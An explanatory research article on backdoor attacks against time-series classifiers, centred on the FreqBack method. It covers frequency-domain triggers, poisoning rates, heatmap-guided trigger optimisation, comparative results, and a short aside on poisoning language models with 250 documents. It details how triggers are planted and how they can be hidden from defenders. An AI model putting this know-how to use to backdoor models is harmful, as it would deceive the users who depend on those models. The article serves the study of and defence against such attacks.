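# Frequency-domain triggers in backdoor attacks on time-series models

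## What is a backdoor trigger, and what does it mean to place one in the frequency domain?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a machine-learning model. The model works as its user expects on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model gives an answer that the attacker chose. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a backdoored image classifier for American road signs. It lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean images, but mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign had a small sticker on it.

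Researchers have since applied the idea to time series, which are measurements ordered in time, such as acceleration at the wrist, electrical activity at the scalp (an electroencephalogram, or EEG), or the power that a household device draws. A classifier for such data assigns a stretch of the recording, called a window, to a class, such as one of four physical activities. A trigger for this kind of model is a change to the waveform. The attacker can specify the change moment by moment, for example as a short blip near the start of the window, or by frequency, for example as a little extra strength at 40 cycles per second. A trigger specified by frequency is called a frequency-domain trigger, or spectral trigger.

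### Planting a backdoor and measuring it

Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters $\theta$ to lower a loss $\ell$, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the right label. To plant a backdoor, the attacker typically copies some training examples, adds the trigger to the copies and relabels them with the target class, the class that triggered inputs should receive. The model then trains on clean and triggered examples together. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain*, the paper behind the FreqBack attack, write the joint objective as

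$$\min_\theta \sum_{(X,y)\in D} \ell\big(f_\theta(X),\,y\big) + \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde X),\,\tilde y\big)$$

Here $X$ is a clean example with its correct label $y$, $\tilde X$ is the same example with the trigger added, and $\tilde y$ is the target label. The first term penalises mistakes on clean data, and the second penalises any answer other than the target on triggered data. Since $X$ and $\tilde X$ differ only in the trigger, the model must make its output depend on the trigger to satisfy both terms. The objective doesn't restrict the trigger's form, so the trigger can be a patch of pixels, a pulse or a sinusoid.

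After planting a backdoor, the attacker must also get the trigger into an input once the model is in use. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data. With sensors, controlling the test data means inserting a waveform into a live signal. In *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2020) chose short repeating pulses as their trigger because similar interference already occurs during EEG recording, but they left a hardware version to later work.

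Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. *Clean accuracy* is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. It has to stay close to that of an honestly trained model, since a user who checks the model on held-out data will otherwise reject it. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, give it a formal definition, with $T$ as the function that adds the trigger:

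$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\big[f_\theta(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \;\big|\; y \neq y_{\text{target}}\big]$$

The condition on the right excludes inputs that already belong to the target class. Without it, a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would score 50% on a balanced two-class test. Huang and colleagues omit the condition from their verbal definition, but it holds in the experiments where they give every triggered input a random target label other than its true one. Where they use a single target class, the rates they report for an EEG test set of 80 recordings are all multiples of 1/31, which suggests that they dropped the recordings already in that class.

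A trigger can also change a model's answers without any backdoor, by disturbing the signal. Meng and colleagues measured this effect by adding their pulses to the test data of models trained on clean data. The worst case was a network that detects the brain's response to spelling errors, which assigned 28% of the test recordings to the target class when the strongest pulses were added. After poisoning, the rate was 99%. An ASR is therefore most informative when reported with the rate for the same trigger on an unpoisoned model.

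The *poisoning rate* is the share of training examples that carry the trigger, but papers calculate it with different denominators. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) backdoored an image classifier with 250 poisoned pictures. They report a rate of 5% because they divide by the 5,000 pictures in one class, but the rate is 0.5% of the full training set of 50,000. Meng and colleagues divide the number of poisoned recordings by the number of clean ones, so their 10% is about 9% of all recordings. Forecasting, where a model predicts the next stretch of several parallel channels, needs more than one rate. In *TimeGuard*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) use one rate for time points (3%) and another for channels (30%).

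Poisoning rates in attacks on time-series classifiers tend to be high. Meng and colleagues use 10% in their main tests, although 1% was enough for an average attack success rate of 80% on one of their three datasets. Huang and colleagues train with 50% backdoor data, which they describe as an ideal scenario for the attacker. Work on language models raises doubt about whether the rate is the right quantity to measure. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor at every size, while 100 did not. For the largest models, which saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. It is an open question whether classifiers of sensor data behave the same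 way. Their training sets are often tiny (one used by Huang and colleagues has 220 recordings, so a 50% rate means 110). If the count matters more than the share, a 50% rate on such a set is a poor guide to the rate an attacker would need on a large one.

### The data supplier and the trainer

Attack papers assume one of two main types of attacker. A data supplier can contribute examples to a training set but has no part in the training. Tran and colleagues assume this attacker, as do Meng and colleagues, who have in mind someone who helps collect the recordings or publishes a poisoned dataset for others to download. A trainer controls the whole process. This could be a cloud service that trains models to order, or someone who trains a model and uploads it to a public repository. Gu and colleagues wrote about the trainer, and FreqBack assumes one too. NIST calls the supplier's capability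 "training data control" and the ability to set a model's parameters "model control".

The trainer has the easier job because they can fit the trigger and the model to each other. Huang and colleagues compute triggers against the current model, fine-tune the model on them, and repeat this for three rounds with new triggers each time. A supplier must finalize every poisoned example before training begins and doesn't control the victim's architecture or training settings. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2022) designed the attack in *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* for both positions. A generator network makes a separate trigger for each recording and is trained in alternation with a classifier. An attacker who is the trainer releases that classifier, while a supplier keeps it and uses the generator to poison about 10% of the training data, on which the victim trains a new classifier as usual. A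 high ASR for a trainer is therefore not evidence that the same trigger would work for a supplier, which matters when interpreting FreqBack's results.

What the defender can inspect also depends on the attacker's role. Someone who downloads a finished model has the model and some data of their own, but no poisoned examples. Someone who trains on outside data has the poisoned examples and can plot, filter or statistically analyze them. An attacker who supplies data therefore has to hide the trigger in both the training set and the live signal, while one who trains the model has to hide it only in the live signal.

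A supplier may not control the labels either. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where attackers can submit files but antivirus tools assign the labels. Attackers can work within this limit by using *clean-label poisoning*, in which every altered training example keeps its correct label. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) contrasts it with dirty-label poisoning, which gives triggered examples the attacker's label and is often the easiest kind for defenders to filter out. That judgement comes from images, where a plane labelled "bird" is an obvious error. A wrong label on a sensor recording is probably less obvious. Meng and colleagues remark that people cannot easily tell by eye whether an EEG signal is valid.

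Correct labels make a backdoor harder to plant. When $\tilde y = y$, what the model learns from the first term of the joint objective can also satisfy the second. When Turner and colleagues added a trigger only to pictures of the target class, the ASR passed 50% for just one class, even at 25% poisoning. The model could classify the pictures by their content, so training did little to make it rely on the trigger. The attack began to work when they made the poisoned pictures harder to recognise before adding the trigger, either by shifting them part of the way towards another class with a generative model, or by adding small perturbations that raise the loss of a separately trained classifier. According to NIST, clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples than attacks that change the labels.

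### From samples to frequencies

A sensor delivers a list of samples $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$, taken $f_s$ times a second. The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) rewrites the list as a sum of sinusoids. The transform and its inverse are

$$X_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i kn/N}, \qquad x_n = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} X_k\, e^{2\pi i kn/N}$$

The first formula turns $N$ samples into $N$ complex coefficients, and the second recovers the samples exactly. The Python library NumPy uses this form of the inverse. The two exponents must have opposite signs. Huang and colleagues print both with a minus sign, presumably a misprint, since applying their two formulas in succession would return the signal reversed in time and far too small.

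For $k \le N/2$, coefficient $X_k$ describes the oscillation at frequency $k f_s/N$. Its magnitude $|X_k|$ is proportional to the oscillation's *amplitude*. Its angle gives the *phase*, which is the oscillation's position in its cycle at the start of the window. A slight delay to a steady oscillation changes its phase but not its amplitude.

Because sensor readings are real numbers, $X_{N-k}$ is the complex conjugate of $X_k$, with the same magnitude and the opposite phase. The second half of the list of coefficients therefore mirrors the first and adds no information. An attacker who edits coefficient $k$ must make the matching edit at $N-k$, or the inverse transform will return complex numbers. The mirror point is at half the sampling rate, called the *Nyquist frequency*, which is the highest frequency the samples can represent. A faster oscillation appears in the samples as a slower one,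 an effect called aliasing.

Take a one-second window of 200 samples at 200 Hz. Neighbouring coefficients are 1 Hz apart and the Nyquist frequency is 100 Hz. Let the signal be white noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, which means that every sample is an independent random draw and that, on average, all frequencies carry equal power. The trigger is a 40 Hz sinusoid of amplitude 0.1:

$$t_n = 0.1\,\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi \cdot 40\, n}{200}\right)$$

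A real sinusoid is a combination of two complex exponentials, one at $k=40$ and one at the mirrored position $k=160$, each with half the amplitude. In the DFT sum for $k=40$, the exponential at 40 cancels against the one in the formula, so that 200 equal terms of magnitude 0.1/2 add up in step. The other exponential makes a whole number of turns and sums to zero. What remains is a coefficient of magnitude

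$$0.1 \times \frac{200}{2} = 10$$

at 40 Hz, with its mirror image at $k=160$ and zeros everywhere else.

The DFT of a sum is the sum of the DFTs, so the trigger adds this coefficient to the noise's coefficient at 40 Hz. The noise coefficients have a typical (root-mean-square) magnitude of $\sqrt{200 \times 0.5^2} \approx 7.1$. Noise and trigger add as complex numbers, so the magnitude at 40 Hz rises by the full 10 only when their phases match. When their phases are opposite, the noise cancels part of the trigger.

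A sinusoid at 40.5 Hz does not complete a whole number of cycles in the window, so its strength leaks into the coefficients around it, with about 6.4 at both 40 and 41 Hz. Real sensor noise is rarely white. The power of an EEG falls off towards high frequencies, an accelerometer on the wrist picks up mostly slow movement, and mains electricity adds a hum at 50 or 60 Hz. How much background a 40 Hz trigger competes with therefore depends on the sensor and where the sensor is placed.

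### Pulses and sinusoids

A spike of height 1 that lasts for a single sample has the same energy as the 40 Hz trigger, since the squared values sum to 1 in both cases. The spike changes one sample out of 200, and its DFT has magnitude 1 at every coefficient. The 40 Hz trigger spans the whole window but changes no sample by more than 0.1, and its energy is all in one mirrored pair of coefficients. In general, the shorter a pattern is in time, the more widely it spreads over the frequencies, and vice versa.

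The trigger that Meng and colleagues use lies closer to the spike. It takes the value $a$ for a fraction $d$ of each period $T$ and is zero for the rest:

$$p(t) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } (t \bmod T) < dT \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $t \bmod T$ is the time since the current period began. With their main settings, $T = 0.2$ seconds and $d = 10\%$, the trigger is a 20-millisecond pulse repeated five times a second. A single pulse would spread its energy over a broad band of frequencies, but the regular repetition concentrates it at zero and at multiples of 5 Hz. Every waveform has a spectrum, but this pulse train does not count as a spectral trigger because its designers set its width, height and spacing in the time domain.

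An attacker who adds a trigger to a live signal may not know when the next window opens, and so may be unable to align the trigger with it. Meng and colleagues therefore started the pulses at a random point in each poisoned recording, and the ASR stayed well above the baseline without any alignment. A steady sinusoid is less sensitive to timing. If the window opens later, the phase of the trigger's coefficient shifts but its magnitude stays at 10, so a model that has learned to respond to amplitude at 40 Hz will still respond.

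An attacker places a trigger in the frequency domain by choosing which DFT coefficients to change and by how much, in amplitude, phase or both, and then applying the inverse DFT to produce a waveform. The victim model usually still receives time-domain samples and doesn't need to compute a Fourier transform. FreqBack places the trigger at frequencies to which the model is sensitive, while Professor X, an attack from 2024, builds its triggers from the spectra of real signals.

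### The other meaning of "spectral"

The *spectral signature* method of Tran and colleagues finds poisoned training examples using a model's internal features, the vectors of numbers that a late layer of the network computes for each input. Its name refers to the spectrum of a matrix, which in linear algebra is the set of its eigenvalues and is unrelated to oscillations. The defender first trains a network on the suspect data. For each class, the defender collects the feature vectors of all its examples, subtracts their mean, and finds the direction in which they vary most, the top singular vector. Each example's score is the square of its centered feature vector's component along that direction. The defender discards the examples with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

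The spectral signature method relies on the network giving the trigger a large weight, which pushes the poisoned examples of a class away from the clean ones. When Tran and colleagues added triggered pictures of planes to the class "bird", the largest singular value of the features rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. The same calculation failed on the raw pictures because the trigger was too faint among the ordinary variation. The method does not examine the frequencies of the input, and the triggers in these experiments were small coloured marks. Its name is therefore no reason to expect that a frequency-domain trigger will leave a spectral signature, though it may.

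Both senses of "spectral" can appear in a single paper. Nguyen and colleagues test the singular-value defence, which their tables list as "Spectral". One of the attacks they study, a version of FreqBack for forecasting models, uses a trigger derived from frequency analysis.

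## How does an attacker find the frequencies to which a model is sensitive?

An attacker who controls the training can measure a model's sensitivity to each frequency by adding a weak oscillation at that frequency to a set of recordings and noting how much the model's loss rises. Huang and colleagues use these measurements to guide how their attack, FreqBack, computes its triggers. They also argue that earlier attacks on time-series classifiers were weak because their triggers were at the wrong frequencies, though their experiments provide less support for this explanation than for the effectiveness of FreqBack.

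### The frequency heatmap

To test frequency $k$, Huang and colleagues start from an empty spectrum, set coefficient $k$ and its mirror image at $N-k$ to 1, and apply the inverse DFT. The result, $u_k$, is a pure cosine. They add it with strength $\lambda$ to channel $m$ of every recording, leave the other channels alone, and average the rise in loss over the dataset $D$:

$$S_{k,m} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(X,y)\in D}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(X+\lambda u_k^{(m)}),\,y\big)-\ell\big(f_\theta(X),\,y\big)\Big]$$

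Here $y$ is the correct label, so a high value means that a weak cosine at this frequency makes the model less confident in the right answers. The values for all frequencies and channels form the *frequency heatmap*. The heatmap has the same mirror symmetry as the spectrum, so in the published plots low frequencies lie at both ends and the highest in the middle.

The measurement is quick for short recordings. UWave, a dataset of hand gestures, has 352 training recordings with 315 time steps and three channels. The procedure perturbs the whole set 945 times, which requires about 333,000 classifications, half of them redundant because of the symmetry. This took 6.5 seconds for a recurrent network.

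There is a shortcut when $\lambda$ is small, since the rise in loss is then close to $\lambda$ times the slope of the loss in the direction of the cosine:

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(X+\lambda u_k),y\big)-\ell\big(f_\theta(X),y\big)\approx\lambda\,\big\langle\nabla_X\ell,\;u_k\big\rangle$$

*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) proves that applying a unitary transform, such as a suitably scaled DFT, to a function's gradient gives the gradient in the new basis. An attacker can therefore compute the slope for every frequency with one backward pass per recording. Adding the cosines one by one takes longer, but it captures effects that the linear approximation misses.

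The idea comes from image classification, where *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) used such maps to compare differently trained networks. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) defines the image version as a map of the model's error rate when the added wave has a random sign. FreqBack's cosine always has the same sign and peaks at the first sample. If a 40 Hz sine affected a model's output but a 40 Hz cosine did not, the model's score at 40 Hz would be low. The score would also be near zero if the cosine raised the loss on half the recordings and lowered it equally on the rest. Models trained on windows that start at arbitrary moments are probably sensitive to both phases, so the first case may be rare.

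A more basic limitation is that the heatmap measures how easily a frequency disturbs the correct answer, while the attacker wants the model to reliably learn a particular wrong answer. Different frequencies may suit these two purposes.

### Fitting the trigger and retraining

The trigger is a set of DFT coefficients $p$, one list per channel, which the inverse transform $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns into a waveform. Huang and colleagues find it by gradient descent on a loss with three parts:

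$$\min_p\;\ell\big(f_\theta(X+\mathcal{F}^{-1}(p)),\,\tilde y\big)+\alpha\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert S_{*,m}-p_{*,m}\rVert_2^2+\beta\Big(\lVert p\rVert_2^2+\lVert\mathcal{F}^{-1}(p)\rVert_2^2\Big)$$

The first part pushes the model's answer towards the target label $\tilde y$. (The paper has $y$ here, its symbol for the correct label, but with that label the trigger would only strengthen the right answer.) The second part pulls the trigger's spectrum towards the heatmap $S$, and the third keeps the trigger small. The weights are $\alpha=30$ and $\beta=10$. A signal's energy is the same in time and in frequency up to a constant factor, so the two norms in the third part are proportional, and penalising both is equivalent to penalising one more heavily.

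The second part is odd if taken literally, because $S$ consists of real numbers in units of loss, while $p$ consists of complex numbers in units of the signal. Making them equal would fix the trigger's size as well as the shape of its spectrum, and would pull every phase towards zero, where all the cosines peak together at the start of the window. The published plots do not fit this reading, since for a recurrent network on Epilepsy, a set of accelerometer recordings, the heatmap's axis runs to about 4 and the trigger's to about 0.0015. The implementation presumably rescales one of the two.

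The attacker then fine-tunes the classifier on clean and triggered recordings together. This changes the model's sensitivities, so each of the three rounds begins with a new heatmap and new triggers.

According to the paper's pseudocode, the attacker estimates another heatmap from the test recordings and the backdoored model, then solves the same minimisation again for each test recording instead of reusing a stored trigger. Each triggered input therefore carries a waveform computed for that recording, target and model.

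### Sensitivity and architecture

Huang and colleagues computed heatmaps for five classifiers. The two recurrent networks (BiRNN and LSTM) read a recording step by step while updating an internal state. The two convolutional networks (CNN and TCN) slide short learned filters along the recording. DynamicConv combines convolutions with self-attention, which replaces the value at each moment with a weighted average over all moments. On RacketSports, a set of smartwatch recordings of racket strokes, the recurrent networks reacted most to low frequencies, while the other three models reacted more to middle and high ones. RacketSports recordings have only 30 time steps, so this comparison covers just 15 frequencies above zero. The heatmaps also vary across the other datasets.

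A theoretical result for self-attention points towards low frequencies. Zhang, Tu and Xu, in *SEBSFormer*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, analyse EEG models built from many self-attention layers. They write one layer as a matrix $A$ whose entries are non-negative and whose rows each sum to 1, so that $L$ layers turn the signal $x$ into $A^L x$. If HFC and LFC are the high- and low-frequency parts of a signal, their theorem states that

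$$\lim_{L\to\infty}\frac{\lVert\mathrm{HFC}(A^Lx)\rVert_2}{\lVert\mathrm{LFC}(A^Lx)\rVert_2}=0$$

The proof uses the eigenvalues of $A$. The largest is 1 and belongs to a constant signal, which averaging leaves unchanged. The others are smaller in magnitude, so repeated multiplication by $A$ shrinks their contributions exponentially.

A simple averaging layer weakens high frequencies more than low ones. Suppose that each layer replaces every sample with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. Each layer then multiplies the amplitude of an oscillation at frequency $f$ by $\cos^2(\pi f/f_s)$, where $f_s$ is the sampling rate. At a sampling rate of 200 Hz, a 40 Hz oscillation keeps 65% of its amplitude after one layer and 8% after six, whereas a 5 Hz oscillation keeps 96% after six.

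The theorem simplifies real networks by assuming the same matrix in every layer and omitting the residual connections that carry each layer's input past the averaging step. Zhang and colleagues also assume that fast oscillations roughly line up with the directions that $A$ suppresses. In the limit, slow oscillations disappear along with fast ones, leaving only a constant. The theorem therefore describes general smoothing, and the rate of decay separates fast oscillations from slow ones, as in the averaging example.

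The theorem doesn't contradict the heatmaps for DynamicConv, because DynamicConv uses self-attention to pool features that convolutions have already extracted. The heatmaps also measure the change in the loss rather than attenuation, and a network can strongly attenuate a frequency and still change its answer because of what gets through. None of the five classifiers is a standard Transformer, which stacks self-attention layers, so FreqBack's heatmaps don't test the prediction for that architecture.

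Other work ties a model's frequency preferences to more than its architecture family. *FreIE* (2025) found that all the time-series models it tested fitted low frequencies best, except TimesNet, which rearranges its input with a two-dimensional Fourier transform and overfitted high frequencies. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) traces part of the preference to the embedding, the first step, which converts raw samples into internal vectors. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that the frequency sensitivity of image classifiers depended on the dataset and training method as well as the architecture. An attacker who knows only that the victim uses a convolutional network can therefore make at best a rough guess about which frequencies it is sensitive to. FreqBack measures the model's sensitivity directly, which is possible because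 its attacker trains the model.

### Results against other attacks

Huang and colleagues tested FreqBack on eight datasets. Besides UWave, Epilepsy and RacketSports, they used artificial signals resembling web traffic (Synthetic), greenhouse gas concentrations (Climate), weekly share prices (Stock), the power use of household devices (ElectricDevices) and EEG recordings labelled by whether the eyes were open or closed (Eye). Seven of the training sets have between 220 and 1,200 time series, and ElectricDevices has 8,926.

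FreqBack was compared with five other attacks on all eight datasets. The static attack overwrites 15 consecutive time steps, half of a RacketSports recording, with a fixed burst of noise. FGSM (fast gradient sign method) shifts every sample by 0.3 in whichever direction makes the target label more likely. PGD (projected gradient descent) takes 20 smaller steps of this kind within the same limit. JSMA selects influential moments in the recording and changes the signal there. TSBA, by Jiang and colleagues, uses a generator network to produce the triggers.

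In the main comparison the target labels are random. Huang and colleagues obtained the following ASRs, in per cent and averaged over the five classifiers:

| Dataset (classes) | Static | FGSM | PGD | JSMA | TSBA | FreqBack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (3) | 71.0 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 75.5 | 41.8 | 95.5 |
| Climate (3) | 85.3 | 77.2 | 86.3 | 73.0 | 46.3 | 96.3 |
| Stock (3) | 56.3 | 77.5 | 88.8 | 81.8 | 34.5 | 98.2 |
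| ElectricDevices (7) | 86.4 | 33.1 | 74.2 | 49.0 | 14.4 | 98.6 |
| Epilepsy (4) | 63.3 | 43.6 | 79.6 | 72.0 | 22.9 | 94.2 |
| RacketSports (4) | 71.5 | 45.3 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 20.7 | 93.1 |
| UWave (8) | 44.8 | 30.4 | 62.0 | 48.9 | 11.8 | 91.1 |
| Eye (2) | 85.0 | 87.0 | 98.8 | 89.3 | 78.5 | 99.0 |
| Mean | 70.5 | 58.7 | 81.8 | 71.5 | 33.9 | 95.8 |

The clean accuracy of the same models, next to that of models without a backdoor, was:

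| Dataset | No backdoor | Static | FGSM | PGD | JSMA | TSBA | FreqBack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 83.8 | 77.6 | 82.0 | 82.3 | 78.8 | 75.9 | 83.7 |
| Climate | 93.3 | 84.8 | 93.0 | 93.8 | 91.5 | 92.8 | 94.3 |
| Stock | 39.8 | 36.3 | 35.5 | 34.0 | 34.2 | 34.2 | 36.5 |
| ElectricDevices | 68.7 | 64.6 | 64.6 | 64.6 | 63.9 | 65.9 | 66.9 |
| Epilepsy | 94.9 | 80.7 | 80.4 | 89.1 | 87.3 | 77.5 | 93.5 |
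| RacketSports | 84.6 | 74.8 | 76.4 | 75.4 | 81.0 | 75.1 | 81.6 |
| UWave | 78.6 | 60.5 | 66.1 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 65.0 | 79.5 |
| Eye | 96.0 | 79.5 | 87.3 | 94.5 | 92.0 | 83.3 | 94.5 |
| Mean | 80.0 | 69.9 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 74.9 | 71.2 | 78.8 |

FreqBack has the highest average ASR on every dataset and lowers clean accuracy by about one point on average. The largest drop is 3.3 points on Stock, where even the models without a backdoor do little better than guessing. But on the plain CNN, FreqBack's ASR was only 77% to 84% on four of the datasets. On two of those, Climate and Epilepsy, the static attack reached 100%, though it reduced accuracy more. The paper's introduction gives the static attack's ASR on Synthetic with the CNN as 66.0% and its accuracy as 34.7%, but the results table swaps these numbers. The table is presumably right, since its averages are consistent with its values.

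TSBA's generator receives the recording but not the target label, so it has no information about which of several wrong answers the attacker wants. Its low ASR here is therefore weak evidence about the quality of its triggers. A trigger that always produced a wrong answer, but without regard to the target, would hit the target one time in seven on UWave (14%), one in six on ElectricDevices (17%), one in three on the datasets with four classes and one in two on those with three. TSBA scores a little below these figures on all of these datasets and does well only on Eye, where there is just one wrong answer. Huang and colleagues also attribute the failure to the generator's limited information about the target.

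When all triggered inputs share one target, the ASR gap nearly closes. TSBA averages 95.6% over the eight datasets and FreqBack 99.3%, though TSBA is ahead on UWave, with 99.0% to FreqBack's 97.1%. FreqBack's remaining advantage is mostly in clean accuracy, which averages 79.5% against 74.4%. Part of that difference may come from the experimental setting. Jiang and colleagues poison 10% of the data, limit the trigger to 10% of the signal's range, and report an accuracy loss of roughly 2.4 points when the attacker trains the model. Their ASR was 100% in 19 of 39 combinations of dataset and classifier and averaged 98.2% in the other 20. With 50% backdoor data and a different set of classifiers, TSBA lost 5.6 points of accuracy. Most of the loss on ElectricDevices came from the CNN, whose accuracy fell from 60.5% to 29.2%.

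TimeTrojan is a stronger competitor to FreqBack. *Towards Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning based Time Series Classification* (2022), which shares three authors with the FreqBack paper, introduced it as a search for triggers that satisfy several objectives at once. It reported an ASR of 100% in most tests on six classifiers and six datasets. Huang and colleagues ran a version that uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies a population of candidate triggers and keeps the best. With random target labels, its ASR was higher than FreqBack's on Climate (100% to 96.3%) and RacketSports (95.7% to 93.1%) but lower on Epilepsy (89.5% to 94.2%). FreqBack kept more clean accuracy on all three datasets, by 2.3 to 5.5 points. This range corrects an error in the printed Climate average, which is given as 90.0 for values that average 92.0.

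FreqBack's clearest advantage over TimeTrojan is speed. The times below, in seconds, are for making triggers for a whole training set with the BiRNN.

| Dataset | TSBA | TimeTrojan | FreqBack, total | of which heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RacketSports | 19.4 | 7,690.8 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Epilepsy | 13.2 | 44,233.2 | 12.2 | 2.9 |
| UWave | 28.2 | 123,027.5 | 18.9 | 6.5 |

TimeTrojan needed 34 hours for UWave, partly because it processed recordings one at a time. FreqBack is modestly faster than TSBA, with almost no difference on Epilepsy. The FreqBack paper attributes most of the method's running time to the heatmap, but by these figures the heatmap takes between 6% and 34%. The rest is spent optimising individual triggers, which has to be repeated for every new input. TSBA spends most of its time training its generator, which can then produce a trigger in one pass.

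### Is frequency mismatch the root cause of weak attacks?

After comparing spectra, Huang and colleagues concluded that "the root cause" of earlier attacks' poor performance was a mismatch between the frequencies in their triggers and those to which the model was sensitive. On RacketSports, the BiRNN was most sensitive to low frequencies, but the static and PGD triggers had more energy in the middle range, and TSBA's had more in the middle and high ranges. On UWave, FreqBack's triggers followed the heatmaps of both the BiRNN and the CNN.

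The most direct test is to remove the heatmap from FreqBack and leave everything else in place. Their ablation does this on seven datasets, and adds two variants that perturb only low or only high frequencies. These are the resulting ASRs in per cent, averaged over the five classifiers:

| Dataset | No heatmap term | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only | With heatmap term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
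| Synthetic | 94.5 | 94.9 | 90.5 | 95.5 |
| Climate | 95.0 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 96.3 |
| Stock | 100.0 | 99.5 | 98.8 | 98.2 |
| Epilepsy | 94.5 | 94.9 | 91.6 | 94.2 |
| RacketSports | 93.8 | 93.4 | 94.8 | 93.1 |
| UWave | 88.2 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 91.1 |
| Eye | 97.0 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Mean | 94.7 | 94.9 | 93.7 | 95.3 |

Without the heatmap, FreqBack succeeds on 88% to 100% of inputs across seven datasets. Adding the heatmap term raises the attack success rate (ASR) by 0.6 points on average and clean accuracy by 0.9 points, but it lowers the ASR on Stock, Epilepsy and RacketSports. PGD's ASR averages 82.9% on the same datasets, so FreqBack has about 95% of its lead over PGD without the heatmap. Huang and colleagues write that most of the best ASRs occur with the heatmap, but the heatmap variant has the best ASR on three of the seven datasets.

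Many of these differences come from only a few predictions. Epilepsy has 55 test recordings, which makes 275 predictions across five classifiers, and the heatmap's effect of −0.3 points is one prediction. The largest gain, 2.9 points on UWave, is 13 predictions out of 440. The tables don't include the spread over repeated training runs, so readers cannot tell which differences would recur.

The results for the single-band variants are stronger evidence against the explanation. If matching the model's sensitivity were decisive, high-frequency triggers should fail on the two recurrent networks. If the ASR on those two fell from 95% to 50%, for example, the average over five classifiers would drop by 18 points. The largest drop in the table is 4 points, on Synthetic. On RacketSports, the dataset used to show that recurrent networks are more sensitive to low frequencies, the high-frequency variant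 has the highest ASR of all. A likely reason is that training on triggered data makes a model responsive to the trigger's frequencies even if it wasn't before.

A weaker form of the explanation could still be true. The first part of FreqBack's loss already sends gradients through the model, and the result of Krishnamachari and colleagues implies that those gradients contain the model's sensitivity to each frequency. An optimiser may therefore find the sensitive frequencies without a heatmap, and triggers made without the heatmap term might match the heatmap anyway. The same could be true of triggers from TimeTrojan, which has no frequency term but does about as well as FreqBack. Plots of the spectra of these two kinds of trigger would help to test this, but Huang and colleagues don't include them.

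PGD also follows gradients, but its triggers didn't match the frequencies to which the model is sensitive, probably in part because it keeps only the sign of each gradient value. Reducing a smooth wave to its signs produces a square wave, which has energy at many additional frequencies. PGD also has a hard limit of 0.3 per sample, while FreqBack only penalises size. Judging by the axes of the published spectra, FreqBack's triggers had peaks roughly four to seven times as high as PGD's in the examples from Climate, Stock and Eye. For the CNN on Synthetic, the peaks were about equal, and so were the ASRs, at 79.0% for FreqBack and 80.0% for PGD. In the Epilepsy example, FreqBack's trigger for the BiRNN was hundreds of times smaller than PGD's but still reached an ASR of 100%, against 83.6% for PGD. Peaks are a crude measure of size, but these examples show that the main comparison doesn't use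 triggers of equal strength.

PGD generalised poorly on Epilepsy. Its ASR was 98.3% on the training recordings, slightly above FreqBack's 97.4%, but fell to 79.6% on the test recordings, compared with 94.2% for FreqBack. Huang and colleagues credit the heatmap with finding features that carry over to new data, but the variant without it reached 94.5% on the same test recordings.

Jiang and colleagues provide some independent support for the broader idea that a trigger's shape matters. They compared a fixed block of extreme values at the start of the recording with mains-electricity noise repeated along its whole length. Across 39 combinations of dataset and classifier, the ASR ranged from 42.5% to 62.4% for the block and from 64.3% to 80.6% for the noise. The noise is concentrated at a few frequencies, but it also changes every sample in the recording, while the block changes only 5% of them,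 so either property might explain the noise's higher ASR.

### Backdoor or adversarial example?

FGSM, PGD and JSMA began as ways to construct *adversarial examples*, inputs with small changes that mislead a model with no backdoor. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025) presents SFAttack, which constructs adversarial examples for time-series classifiers in the frequency domain. FreqBack's final step belongs to the same family of attacks, because for each test recording it searches for a small waveform that moves the model's answer to the target.

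FreqBack's ASR therefore combines the response that the model learned during backdoor training with any vulnerability to optimised perturbations that it already had. Testing the triggers on models trained only on clean data would separate the two. Meng and colleagues ran this control for their pulses, but Huang and colleagues report no such test. If a clean model gave the target answer 20% of the time, the backdoor would account for most of the 95.8% ASR, but if it did so 90% of the time, the backdoor would add little.

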